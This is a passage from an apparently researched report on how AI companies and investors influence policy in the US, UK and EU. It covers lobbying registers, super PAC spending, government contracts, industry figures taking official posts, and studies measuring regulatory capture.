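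Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for six companies in the second quarter of 2026, up from the 307 that Fortune (2026) reported for the first quarter. The 324 amount to more than one lobbyist for every two members of Congress. Alphabet had 111, and 31 lobbyists from outside firms worked for at least two of the six companies.

### Ministers' diaries in Britain

The US has no general register of whom legislators meet. The White House has sometimes published visitor logs, and the Tech Transparency Project used those from the Obama years to compare visits by the chief lobbyists of the 50 companies and groups that spent most on lobbying. Google's chief lobbyist had visited 128 times, more than those of the whole telecoms and cable industry combined. But those visits took place well before the current AI boom.

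Britain publishes more. Under the Ministerial Code, the rulebook for ministers, the government discloses ministers' meetings with people from outside government. *Opening up government ministers’ meetings with lobbyists* (2023), by mySociety, a charity that runs a freedom-of-information website, noted that the government usually volunteers few details about the meetings.

Journalists' counts of meetings between technology companies and the UK government aren't directly comparable because they cover different officials. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* reported that Google had 46 meetings with ministers and senior civil servants in the second half of 2024, more than any other technology company, while the Labour government was drafting AI legislation. Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025) counted only the meetings of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. He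 had 15 meetings with seven companies or their representatives from January to March 2025, up from ten in the previous quarter.

Opposition politicians said that Kyle was neglecting British firms. The head of UKAI, a trade body for the British AI industry, told City AM, a London business newspaper, that "our voice is not being heard". City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close* also reports Kyle's defence that he was acting as a buyer. He invited large technology companies to bring "your best ideas, your best tech, and your best price". The British public sector spends £21 billion a year on digital infrastructure, so meeting suppliers is part of a technology minister's job.

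Kyle's defence is weaker for meetings about regulation. Documents that Democracy for Sale obtained under freedom-of-information law describe a 25-minute meeting with Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Hassabis agreed to act as a "sense check" from industry on the government's work on AI opportunities, legislation and safety. In January 2025 he received a formal advisory role in the government's AI plan.

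Ministers had good reasons to consult Hassabis. Few people know more about where AI is heading, and Google's bias may differ from that of a company that sells only AI. But the legislation would have applied to his employer. Krishna and Morgan's reasoning implies that ministers would have learned more by also consulting an informed critic with the opposite bias. The documents don't establish how often the government consulted him or whether his advice changed any policy.

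The published lists also leave out influential advisers. The Guardian's *Starmer adviser held 16 undisclosed meetings with top US tech bosses* reported that Varun Chandra, business adviser to the prime minister, Keir Starmer, met executives of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Apple and Meta between October 2024 and October 2025. They discussed regulatory changes, AI and the second Trump administration, and in one meeting Chandra offered to help an executive meet Starmer directly. At the time, the government was working out energy subsidies and easier planning approval for data centres. Ministers' diaries included none of the 16 meetings because Chandra was an adviser, not a minister.

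Spotlight on Corruption's *Business groups providing hospitality get most government meetings, new analysis reveals* (2025) compared meetings, hospitality and staff secondments at six British economic departments from 2019 to 2024. The business groups that gave a department the most hospitality also had the most meetings with its ministers and senior officials. Hospitality may help companies get meetings, but it could equally be that large companies with a lot of business before a department both give more hospitality and have more meetings. The study wasn't specific to technology.

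### Brussels

Organisations that lobby the European Union declare a yearly budget in its Transparency Register. In 2025, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, added up the technology industry's declarations and got €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. This figure covers the whole digital industry, so it isn't comparable with the American ones, which cover a handful of large companies. The declarations are also so imprecise that Transparency International EU's *Deep pockets open doors* (2024) could only put the total for all industries between €1.6 billion and €2.4 billion.

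The European Commission, which drafts EU law, has published records of its high-level meetings with lobbyists since 2014. Transparency International EU counted 3,363 such meetings on digital issues under Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president until 2019, more than on any other policy area. Technology companies therefore had strong connections in Brussels before most politicians had heard of language models. The records leave out meetings with junior officials, although a lobbyist who wants to change the wording of a law may do better with the junior official who is drafting it.

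### Election money

AI companies and investors have also paid for rival campaigns in US elections. They mostly use super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't give to candidates or coordinate with them. By April 2026, the industry had put more than $190 million into super PACs for that year's midterms, according to Tech Oversight, which campaigns against large technology companies.

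Leading the Future is the main fund opposing stricter AI laws. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* names the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the fund's backers. In 2025 Meta pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to two funds of its own, one of which concentrates on California, according to Issue One.

By September 2026, Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour regulating AI (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that advocates AI regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). The reported $40 million contradicts a claim by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign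 group Alliance for Secure AI Action, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which he made to POGO.

People disagree about what Anthropic wants from its donations. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told Earle that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors", and some members of Congress suspect Anthropic of that motive. The donations are consistent with both that and a sincere belief that AI is dangerous. As with a company's warnings, the rules it asks for are better evidence of its motives than the size of its donations.

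The two sides opposed each other in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. Groups linked to Anthropic provided about $10 million to help Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. That included $3 million that Public First Action passed to a committee supporting him. Leading the Future attacked Bores, and he lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher.

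The result is limited evidence of how the spending affected the race. Voters in Manhattan had many other reasons to choose between two Democrats, and nobody knows how Bores would have done if both funds had stayed out. The result does show that $10 million can't guarantee a seat. The spending may still have discouraged other legislators from specialising in AI regulation, which a super PAC can do without changing any votes.

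Totals for election money also need care, because a donation to a super PAC isn't yet spending on a race. In September, disclosure reports showed that Public First Action still had most of its money. One of its few expenses was an advertisement for Representative Nikki Budzinski of Illinois, which cost roughly $100,000. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to President Trump's political action committee, and that Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft pledged money for the new White House ballroom. The ballroom pledges fall outside these totals because they are neither lobbying nor campaign spending, though the president presumably knows who made them.

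### An experiment on donors and access

Registers can show that donors get meetings, but not that donating is the reason. Legislators may be meeting people who agree with them and who also donate. In 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published an experiment that separated the two explanations.

Kalla and Broockman worked with a campaign group that wanted members of Congress to support a bill. The group asked 191 congressional offices for a meeting with some of its local members, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. Kalla and Broockman randomly chose which offices received an email that called the visitors "local campaign donors" and which received the same email with the words "local constituents" instead.

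The member of Congress or the chief of staff was available in 2.4% of the offices that expected constituents and in 12.5% of those that expected donors. When Kalla and Broockman also counted other senior staff, such as legislative directors, the rates were 5.5% and 18.8%. Because the emails were assigned to offices at random, only the word "donors" or luck could explain the difference, and luck was unlikely.

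The experiment was small, and at rates this low, the first comparison rests on about a dozen meetings. All the offices belonged to one party and heard from one group about one bill. The study measured who attended the meetings, but not whether anyone voted differently afterwards.

It is also weaker evidence about AI companies than about ordinary donors. Most constituents can't get a meeting with a member of Congress, so a donation could improve their chances a lot. The head of OpenAI or Google would get one without donating, because his company matters to the economy and the armed forces. Money may do more for a start-up or an investor whom nobody in Congress has heard of. For the largest companies, it probably affects how officials treat them more than whether officials will see them.

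### When the government is the customer

By July 2025, the US Defense Department had awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That figure is the most the department may order under each contract, and a company can receive much less. Even the full amount would be small for firms of this size. But a military contract also brings regular contact with officers and civil servants, who see what the models can do in their own work.

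In the best-known dispute over these contracts, which began in early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. It then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems. Days later, Anthropic hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with close ties to the Trump administration, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Ben's Bites (*Anthropic hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with strong Trump administration ties*).

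Anthropic's lobbying reports reflect the dispute. Its reports for January to March and April to June both listed military procurement, "Supply Chain Risk" and "Acceptable Use Policy" among their subjects. Its lobbying spending rose to $1.56 million in the first of those quarters, from $840,000 the quarter before. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) noted that OpenAI set a record in the same months, so the dispute can't account for the whole increase.

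Washington used a second power over Anthropic in 2026, when it placed export controls on the company's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. It lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards. The government could cut off the company's sales, and the company had to spend money to repair the relationship, whereas capture theory concentrates on what companies do to governments.

This dependence might affect what officials hear. A company that fears losing its Pentagon contract has a reason to withhold unwelcome news, for example that a model is too unreliable for a task the Pentagon wants it to do. In the terms of Crawford and Sobel's model, the contract gives the adviser a new bias towards what the listener already wants. Anthropic's refusal is evidence that companies don't always give in to this pressure, though the other three companies could see what Anthropic lost by refusing.

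### What the registers leave out

The reports from OpenAI and Anthropic described above do not mention AGI or superintelligence, but the subject may still have come up, because entries can be very general. One of Anthropic's entries reads "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Oversight", which could describe a discussion of human extinction or of routine paperwork.

Filers can choose to be more specific. The AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that employs two former members of Congress, lists "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence" and "Foreign AGI development monitoring" in its *Lobbying Report* (2026). So some lobbyists were talking to Congress about AGI in the spring of 2026. An advocacy group has a reason to advertise this work because its donors want to know about it, while a company has less reason to because journalists and rivals read the same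 forms.

British records are no more informative about what people discussed. UKTN's *DSIT officials met with Google, Anthropic to discuss AI in public services* (2025) quotes some of the purposes the technology department gave for its meetings in late 2024. One with Google was a "chat on AI opportunities and technology in government". Another was for "exploring how AI is being applied to improve lives". One with Anthropic was about "agentic AI" (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and its potential in public services. That subject is close to AGI, but the entry doesn't show whether anyone discussed where such systems might lead.

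Many of the most important conversations may not appear in these records at all. US law treats people as lobbyists only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for a client, so a chief executive who talks to the president over lunch, as several did at the White House in September 2026, doesn't have to be named in a lobbying report. Registers also don't record influence that prevents something from happening. For example, Issue One says the White House intervened to spare the heads of Meta and Alphabet from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety planned for July 2026.

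Freedom-of-information requests can fill some of these gaps in Britain. The service that mySociety described gives users a ready-made request for each published meeting, asking for the agenda and the names of those present. A request of this kind led to the release of the "sense check" document, which is the best evidence in these records of what a company and a government agreed. But minutes include only what people at a meeting decided to write down. A minister who went in thinking AGI was science fiction and came out worried would have the same entry in the register as one who paid no attention.

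## Technology executives and investors in government posts

Many people who move from the AI industry into government have said publicly what they think of AGI, and their decisions in office are known. Some also have to disclose their investments. This evidence reveals more about what an official believes than lobbying forms and ministers' diaries do. It also helps show whether appointing people from the industry brings government people who understand AGI, people who look after their former industry, or both.

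### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on AI and defence. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The other 14 members included Safra Catz, who ran Oracle, Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, and senior scientists from Microsoft and Google. All four companies sold computing services to the government or were trying to.

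The commission's final report, published in March 2021, runs to more than 700 pages and is mostly about competition with China. "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era," the commissioners wrote. They asked Congress to double non-military spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. The commissioners wrote little about AGI. In one short passage, which contains no forecast or plan, they said that more general AI could bring sudden leaps in capability and new risks, and they advised the government to monitor progress and keep such systems aligned with American goals and values.

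The industry members may not be to blame for this. ChatGPT would not be released for another 20 months, and few people in government outside the commission took AGI seriously either. One commissioner, Jason Matheny, had studied risks of human extinction earlier in his career, so the group included someone likely to raise the subject.

CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. It found no sign that he had broken any ethics rule, but the public could not see his financial disclosures at the time.

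The commission closed in October 2021. Schmidt then founded and funded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a permanent private policy organisation meant to continue the commission's work. He chaired it, as he had the commission, and its message was much the same. Ylli Bajraktari, who had run the commission's staff, became the new organisation's head, and several colleagues went with him. The move usefully kept their expertise together, but they now depended on one investor for their pay.

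Schmidt's public statements about AGI have changed a lot. In 2018 he said Elon Musk was "exactly wrong" to be so worried about AI. By April 2025 he was predicting AGI within three to five years. A month earlier, he had published *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued against a government "Manhattan Project" to build AGI. Their argument has three steps:

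1. A state that gets superintelligence first could dominate all the others, so rivals would treat an attempt to build it as a threat to their survival.
2. The project would need enormous data centres, which rivals could easily find.
3. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later with missiles.

According to the paper, this threat would deter every major power from trying, much as nuclear weapons deter nuclear attacks. The second step is the weak point, because rivals may find it hard to tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one, and a developer could spread the work over many sites.

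A government project might also have taken over private laboratories in which people like Schmidt invest. The paper's conclusion therefore suits his financial interests, but someone with no investments who feared a war over AI could have reached it too. In August 2025, he and a co-author argued in the New York Times that Silicon Valley was too preoccupied with AGI and should focus more on using existing AI. Schmidt is one of the best-informed people to have advised Washington on AI, but an official who followed his advice would have had to change course several times.

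### David Sacks and his investments

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former PayPal executive, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025. The post did not require Senate confirmation, which *Trump’s Selection of an “AI Czar” Raises Concerns About Conflicts of Interest*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, identified as a gap in oversight. SFist (2025), summarising a New York Times investigation, reported that Sacks would take the job only if he could keep working at his investment firm, Craft Ventures.

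Sacks could do so because he was a special government employee, a category meant for temporary experts. These employees may work for the government on at most 130 days in any 365, about half a working year, and may still receive a private salary for the same period. Fortune (2024) reported that the appointment didn't require him to sell his assets or disclose them publicly, although conflict-of-interest rules still applied.

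In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren and seven other members of Congress wrote to Sacks to ask how many days he had worked. They calculated that he would have reached the 130-day limit on 25 July if he had worked every business day since the inauguration (Warren's office, 2025). The White House said it counted only the days he did the job, but the public couldn't see the count. Sacks left the post in March 2026, 14 months after he started, and said he had used up his time. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the 130 days had not been consecutive.

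US law makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own finances, but the government can waive the rule if it judges the interest too small to influence the official. Sacks received one waiver for cryptocurrency and another for AI. The cryptocurrency waiver, which The Lever quoted, covered "particular matters of general applicability". These are rules that affect a whole industry, and an adviser on industry policy spends most of his time on them.

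Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) carried a report that Sacks had sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but that he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, said Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon granted in advance. Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of investments at a substantial cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. Weiss (2025), in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*, cited an ethics office memo showing that Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency holdings, of which at least $85 million was Sacks's own.

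The number of investments is a poor measure of the size of the conflict. If Sacks held $10,000 in each of 400 companies, he would have $4 million at stake, which is small for a billionaire. A single $50 million stake in an AI company would matter much more.

### What Sacks and Krishnan believed about AGI

In August 2025 Sacks wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", referring to forecasts of a "rapid take-off" in which one company's model improves itself, leaves every competitor behind and becomes a superintelligence. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduced his reasons, which were that the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising in different skills. According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

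Sacks had clearly thought about recursive self-improvement, which put him ahead of many officials. But his evidence counts only against the forecast that one company will win. Five companies with similar models could all reach AGI within a year of each other, and the consequences for jobs and human control would be just as serious.

Sriram Krishnan, who worked with Sacks as senior adviser on AI, went further, writing that month that the notion of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong". He was responding to OpenAI's release of GPT-5, which had disappointed many people. One product launch is weak evidence about a forecast that covers several years, and AI systems improved a great deal over the next 16 months.

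David Sacks didn't become more worried as AI systems improved. In September 2026, he told CBS News that fear of AI "is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). The same month, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that he had suggested a researcher's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated". The resignation had set off a new push for AI rules.

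Sacks's actions in office fit his opinions. He repeatedly urged Trump to act against state AI laws, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge those it considered onerous. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for months to override state laws. After leaving the post, Sacks praised a change to the June 2026 order on government reviews of new models, which cut the voluntary review from 90 days to 30. According to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026), he called it a "game changer" because laboratories could comply without delaying their releases.

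Krishnan's record is less predictable. He worked at Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter, among other companies, before joining Andreessen Horowitz as a partner, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (Revolving Door Project, 2026), a hostile profile. Yet in May 2026 he helped arrange for Google, Microsoft and xAI to let the government examine their models before release, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026). Early access is one of the first things a government would want if it expected AGI soon, so an official can take a useful step towards preparing for AGI without believing it is close. Krishnan was probably worried about hacking. His industry contacts may well have made the deal easier.

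Krishnan left at the end of June to set up an outside institution on AI policy, much as Schmidt had done.

### Who ran AI policy after them

Sacks moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which he co-chairs. He kept an advisory role in government but no longer ran AI policy day to day. The council's members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and the investor Marc Andreessen.

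Accounts differ on who led the administration's AI policy. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*, from December 2026, describes Susie Wiles, then White House chief of staff, as the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the previous eight months, who coordinated the departments involved. But in June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that Wiles was not usually involved in day-to-day AI policy. It gave more weight to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who had just imposed export controls on Anthropic, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Both accounts could be right if Wiles settled disputes between departments and left the details to them, or if her role grew over the summer.

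Wiles is a political strategist who has said little in public about AGI. But she listened when Bessent warned that Anthropic's Mythos model could endanger the financial system, and she helped reopen talks with the company. She once worked for Ballard Partners, the lobbying firm that Anthropic hired during its dispute with the Pentagon. Her old job may have helped Anthropic get her attention, but Bessent's warning would explain her interest equally well.

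In September 2026, Trump said he would appoint a new AI czar. Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*, saw the plan as an attempt to improve the industry's image and doubted that it would change much. In early October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton is a former federal prosecutor and former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). He leads a "Super Intelligence Force" that had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its deadline is around the end of January 2027.

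Clayton's career is almost the reverse of Sacks's. He knows a lot about regulation but has no background in building or funding AI companies. His view of AGI is unclear. Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026) quotes him as wanting the country to "stay the leaders in superintelligence", but after Trump's renaming order, he could just mean AI.

Stephen Miller replaced Wiles on 9 November, days after Republicans lost control of Congress (Whisnant, 2026, *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*). Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, left later that month. Miller had reportedly pushed him out for lacking the credentials to do the job (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). Clayton then took on that job as well until the Senate could confirm a successor (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026, *Trump's top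 intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*).

These departures left what The Information called a "void" in its headline. One man was running the intelligence agencies, AI policy and cyber policy, and most of the White House staff who had dealt with AI companies in the spring were gone. A busy official with few expert staff has more reason to rely on what the companies tell him.

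### British politicians who joined AI companies

In Britain, the best-known moves have gone the other way, from politics into technology companies. Nick Clegg, deputy prime minister until 2015, joined Facebook in 2018 and became its president of global affairs. Rishi Sunak, prime minister until July 2024, became a part-time adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025. George Osborne, who was in charge of the Treasury until 2016, joined OpenAI in December 2025 to lead its work with national governments.

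Only Sunak had made policy on advanced AI. In October 2023 he said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases, people could lose control of a superintelligence. He hosted the first international summit on AI safety the following week and founded a government institute to test models. But he said Britain would not "rush to regulate", and he left office without passing an AI law.

Sunak created a public body that checks the models of companies that later hired him. A critic could still argue that he went easy on those companies, but he had favoured light regulation of business long before anyone offered him a job in AI. He said he would give his pay from both companies to charity, which makes a financial motive less likely, though he may still value the status and the access.

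The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, the watchdog that reviewed former ministers' jobs, was concerned that Sunak might appear to give Anthropic unfair access to the government. It advised him not to lobby ministers for the company until two years after he left office, but it had no power to enforce its advice. The government abolished the committee that same month and divided its work between two other bodies. The committee had reviewed only jobs that ministers took within two years of leaving office, so Clegg, who waited more than three years before joining Facebook, and Osborne, who waited more than nine before joining OpenAI, did not need its advice.

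Clegg is also evidence that people who join technology companies don't all adopt the same view of AGI. In 2023, while many AI executives were warning about extinction, he called the language models of the time "quite stupid". That opinion also suited his employer, Meta, which was then giving its models away and had reason to resist alarm about them.

### Staff paid by philanthropies

Like some companies, the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service has helped put people into government. It pays experts in AI and other technologies to work in Congress and federal agencies. Its main early funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a foundation that has spent heavily on preventing an AI catastrophe. Most of the foundation's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

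In October 2023, Politico reported that Horizon fellows were working in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and for the House and Senate committees that handle science and commerce. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group, enough to pay for about 20 fellows for a year if each costs $150,000. There are far fewer fellows than AI lobbyists, but fellows work inside government offices and draft documents there.

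Critics told Politico that the fellows directed Congress's attention to distant catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also noted that some people in this network favoured licences for advanced models, which could protect established companies, and that Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Horizon replied that it takes no positions on policy, doesn't tell fellows what to advise and lets fellows and offices decide placements. A programme whose main funder worries about catastrophe will probably still attract applicants who share that worry.

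Sacks has made the much broader claim that public distrust of AI is the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a $1 billion campaign paid for by donors such as Moskovitz (Fortune, 2025). The donors and their grants are real, but fears about jobs and privacy are common among people who have never heard of the groups they fund.

Schmidt has paid for government staff too. Politico reported in March 2022 that more than a dozen of the roughly 140 people in the White House science office had been his associates. His charity, Schmidt Futures, indirectly paid two of the office's employees. The office's lawyer had raised ethical concerns. Later that year, Politico reported that Schmidt was helping to fund dozens of other jobs in the administration through the Federation of American Scientists, the group that published Stephenson's paper on AGI. Schmidt Futures responded that the science office had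 long been short of money and had used outside funding under earlier presidents.

In 2023 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others supported six AI fellows in Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science selected the fellows.

The same questions apply to all these fellows. Their funders have opinions about AI and may have investments in it, and the fellows may hope to work for the funders' friends afterwards. But unlike Sacks, a fellow with no shares in AI companies doesn't become richer when a rule changes.

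### Expertise and conflicts of interest

The events of 2026 support the argument that government needs people who know the industry. Axios reported that the planned departure of a senior adviser to Cairncross would further reduce the administration's technical expertise. Its sources said that Lutnick, who later controlled Anthropic's exports, had once lacked a firm grasp of his own department's powers. Few people understand frontier models, and many of them own shares in AI companies. A government that excluded all such shareholders would have very few qualified candidates.

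People with money and another career can also be frank when an official who needed the salary might keep quiet. In March 2026, Sacks said the US should "declare victory and get out" of its war with Iran, and Reuters called his statement a rare instance of a prominent Trump official urging an exit.

The narrow outlook of such appointees may be a bigger problem than their shareholdings. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, wants a pause in the pursuit of superintelligence and lobbied against Sacks's policies, but he said Sacks's conflicts of interest were not his main objection: "My bigger problem is his judgment." The council that Sacks co-chairs could reinforce that narrow outlook. Its members Zuckerberg and Andreessen have different businesses, but both want light federal rules and are unlikely to challenge Sacks on them.

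Ian Hogarth had a similar career to Sacks but reached nearly opposite conclusions about AGI. He had invested in dozens of AI start-ups when he published an essay in April 2023 calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". Two months later the British government put him in charge of the team that became its testing institute.

An official's background can't prove his motives. Sacks may have played down AGI because strict rules would hurt his investments. Or he may have believed what he wrote, and invested in AI because he thought it both promising and manageable. It's also unclear which view of AGI would have served his interests, since news that it was close might have made many of his holdings more valuable. Trump wanted light regulation before he appointed Sacks, and would probably have looked for someone else who agreed with him if Sacks had refused. According to Fortune (2025), the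 New York Times concluded only that Sacks "has positioned himself to personally benefit", which he denies.

Financial disclosures could settle the narrower question of whether an official made money from a particular decision, but Sacks's did not contain enough detail. In a May 2025 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren complained that his disclosure form was not public, so nobody outside government could check the facts in his waiver. The filings that did become public omitted the value of his remaining AI and cryptocurrency holdings and the dates of his sales, according to ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site that appears to have reposted the Times investigation. With the dates, an outsider could at least have checked whether he sold before or after the decisions that affected the price.

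## Studies of how AI companies influence policy

Registers and financial disclosures can show that a company had access to an official, but not how it used that access. Researchers have tried to find out by interviewing policy experts, classifying news reports and counting the sources that companies cite to regulators. Several of these researchers are openly worried about the industry's power, so how they define their terms matters as much as what they find.

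### What policy experts said in interviews

Both of the large 2026 studies build on interviews by Wei and colleagues, who spoke to experts for 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024 and promised them anonymity to allow more depth. Wei and colleagues count a policy as capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence brought it about. Failed lobbying therefore doesn't count, and neither does a good law that a company wanted.

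The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways in which companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. These came up most often:

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and goals officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Hold private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Influence over academia | Fund research and promote sympathetic academics | 10 |
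| Information management | Withhold facts or release only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical skill or fame | 7 |
| Influence over the media | Shape what journalists report | 7 |

Companies can set the agenda simply by telling legislators that regulation would let China win an AI race. They can also shift a discussion to technical details. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about strategy using the military's own statistics, and said "it feels like you're just losing." One expert cited OpenAI as an example of information management because it had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

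The status channel bears most directly on AGI. An expert at a technical research organisation described executives who dismiss outside critics as out of date and tell officials that the people who build AI aren't afraid of it because they understand it. At the time, other executives were relying on the same authority as builders to warn about extinction. An official who defers to technical status has no way to choose between the two groups.

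Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried mainly about weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them said this wasn't yet a goal because developers had not managed to commercialise their products, which they have since done.

The counts record how many experts called a channel important, not how much influence companies exert through it. The list may also have prompted some answers. Only two interviewees came from government, both from Congress, so most were describing officials' thinking from outside. None worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. The ranking is dated. Only four experts considered donations and gifts important in early 2024, well before the industry's spending on the 2026 midterms.

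### Counting capture in news reports

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues described a longer list of patterns of corporate capture, 27 in all, and looked for them in 100 news articles. The team came mostly from Trinity College Dublin, Edinburgh, Delft and Carnegie Mellon.

The team drew 25 of the 100 articles at random from a pool that researchers had collected because the stories were about capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories about AI regulation, published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes all 100 as stories from around these events, but the team chose only the Reuters stories that way.

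Two people coded each article separately and then settled their differences. They found 249 instances of capture, and only 11 articles contained none. The most common group of patterns, found in 55 articles, concerned public argument and the production of knowledge, such as hyping a technology, playing down its harms or complaining that rules are unfair. Evasion of the law was the second most common group. The figures were 17% for disregard of existing laws and 14% for self-serving misreadings of them, apparently as shares of the articles.

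The coders also recorded how people justified this behaviour. "Regulation stifles innovation" appeared in 16 articles, complaints about red tape in 15 and appeals to competitiveness in 12.

Another team might well have produced different totals. Before discussing their choices, the two coders had picked exactly the same patterns for 21 articles and no patterns in common for 35.

The choice of articles mattered even more. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-picked articles but only 3% (about two) of the Reuters ones. Yet more than a quarter of federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025. Journalists report copyright lawsuits but rarely routine meetings, so the study measures which kinds of corporate behaviour reach the press and misses companies that influence officials quietly.

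Most of the patterns are attempts at influence, successful or not, and some don't involve trying to influence officials. For example, a company that ignores copyright law when it trains a model counts towards the total even if it has never contacted an official. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or determine what causes it.

One pattern does concern officials' own behaviour, and the coders used it when a government repeated positions that industry favoured and ignored others. In eight articles it appeared alongside the competitiveness argument. But a minister may have cared about competitiveness long before meeting anyone from an AI company.

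The coding scheme is especially awkward for AGI because it counts both speculative promotion of AI's abilities and playing down its risks as capture. One company could be coded for telling a minister that AGI is three years away, and another for saying that there is nothing to worry about. Both codes make sense in a study of corporate tactics, but they don't depend on which company turns out to be right, so the totals can't show whether officials were misled or correctly informed about AGI.

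### What companies submit to regulators

Before a US agency makes a rule, it usually has to invite written comments from the public and consider them. Some scholars fear "information capture", in which companies submit so much technical material that they gain control of the decision.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined part of this fear by counting the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from 10 agencies. The researchers left out comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, and copies from mass campaigns. They used a language model to find the citations, and about four in five of those it found in a test were correct.

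A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table shows how many sources other groups cited for every one a business cited in a comment of the same length.

| Who commented | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Trade associations | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
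| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The ratios are uncertain, and the one for universities and research articles could plausibly be anywhere from 4.6 to 14.6, but the general pattern is clear. Businesses cite little research and rely mostly on websites. Trade associations cite no more research than their members do but far more law, which suggests that companies leave legal arguments to the associations.

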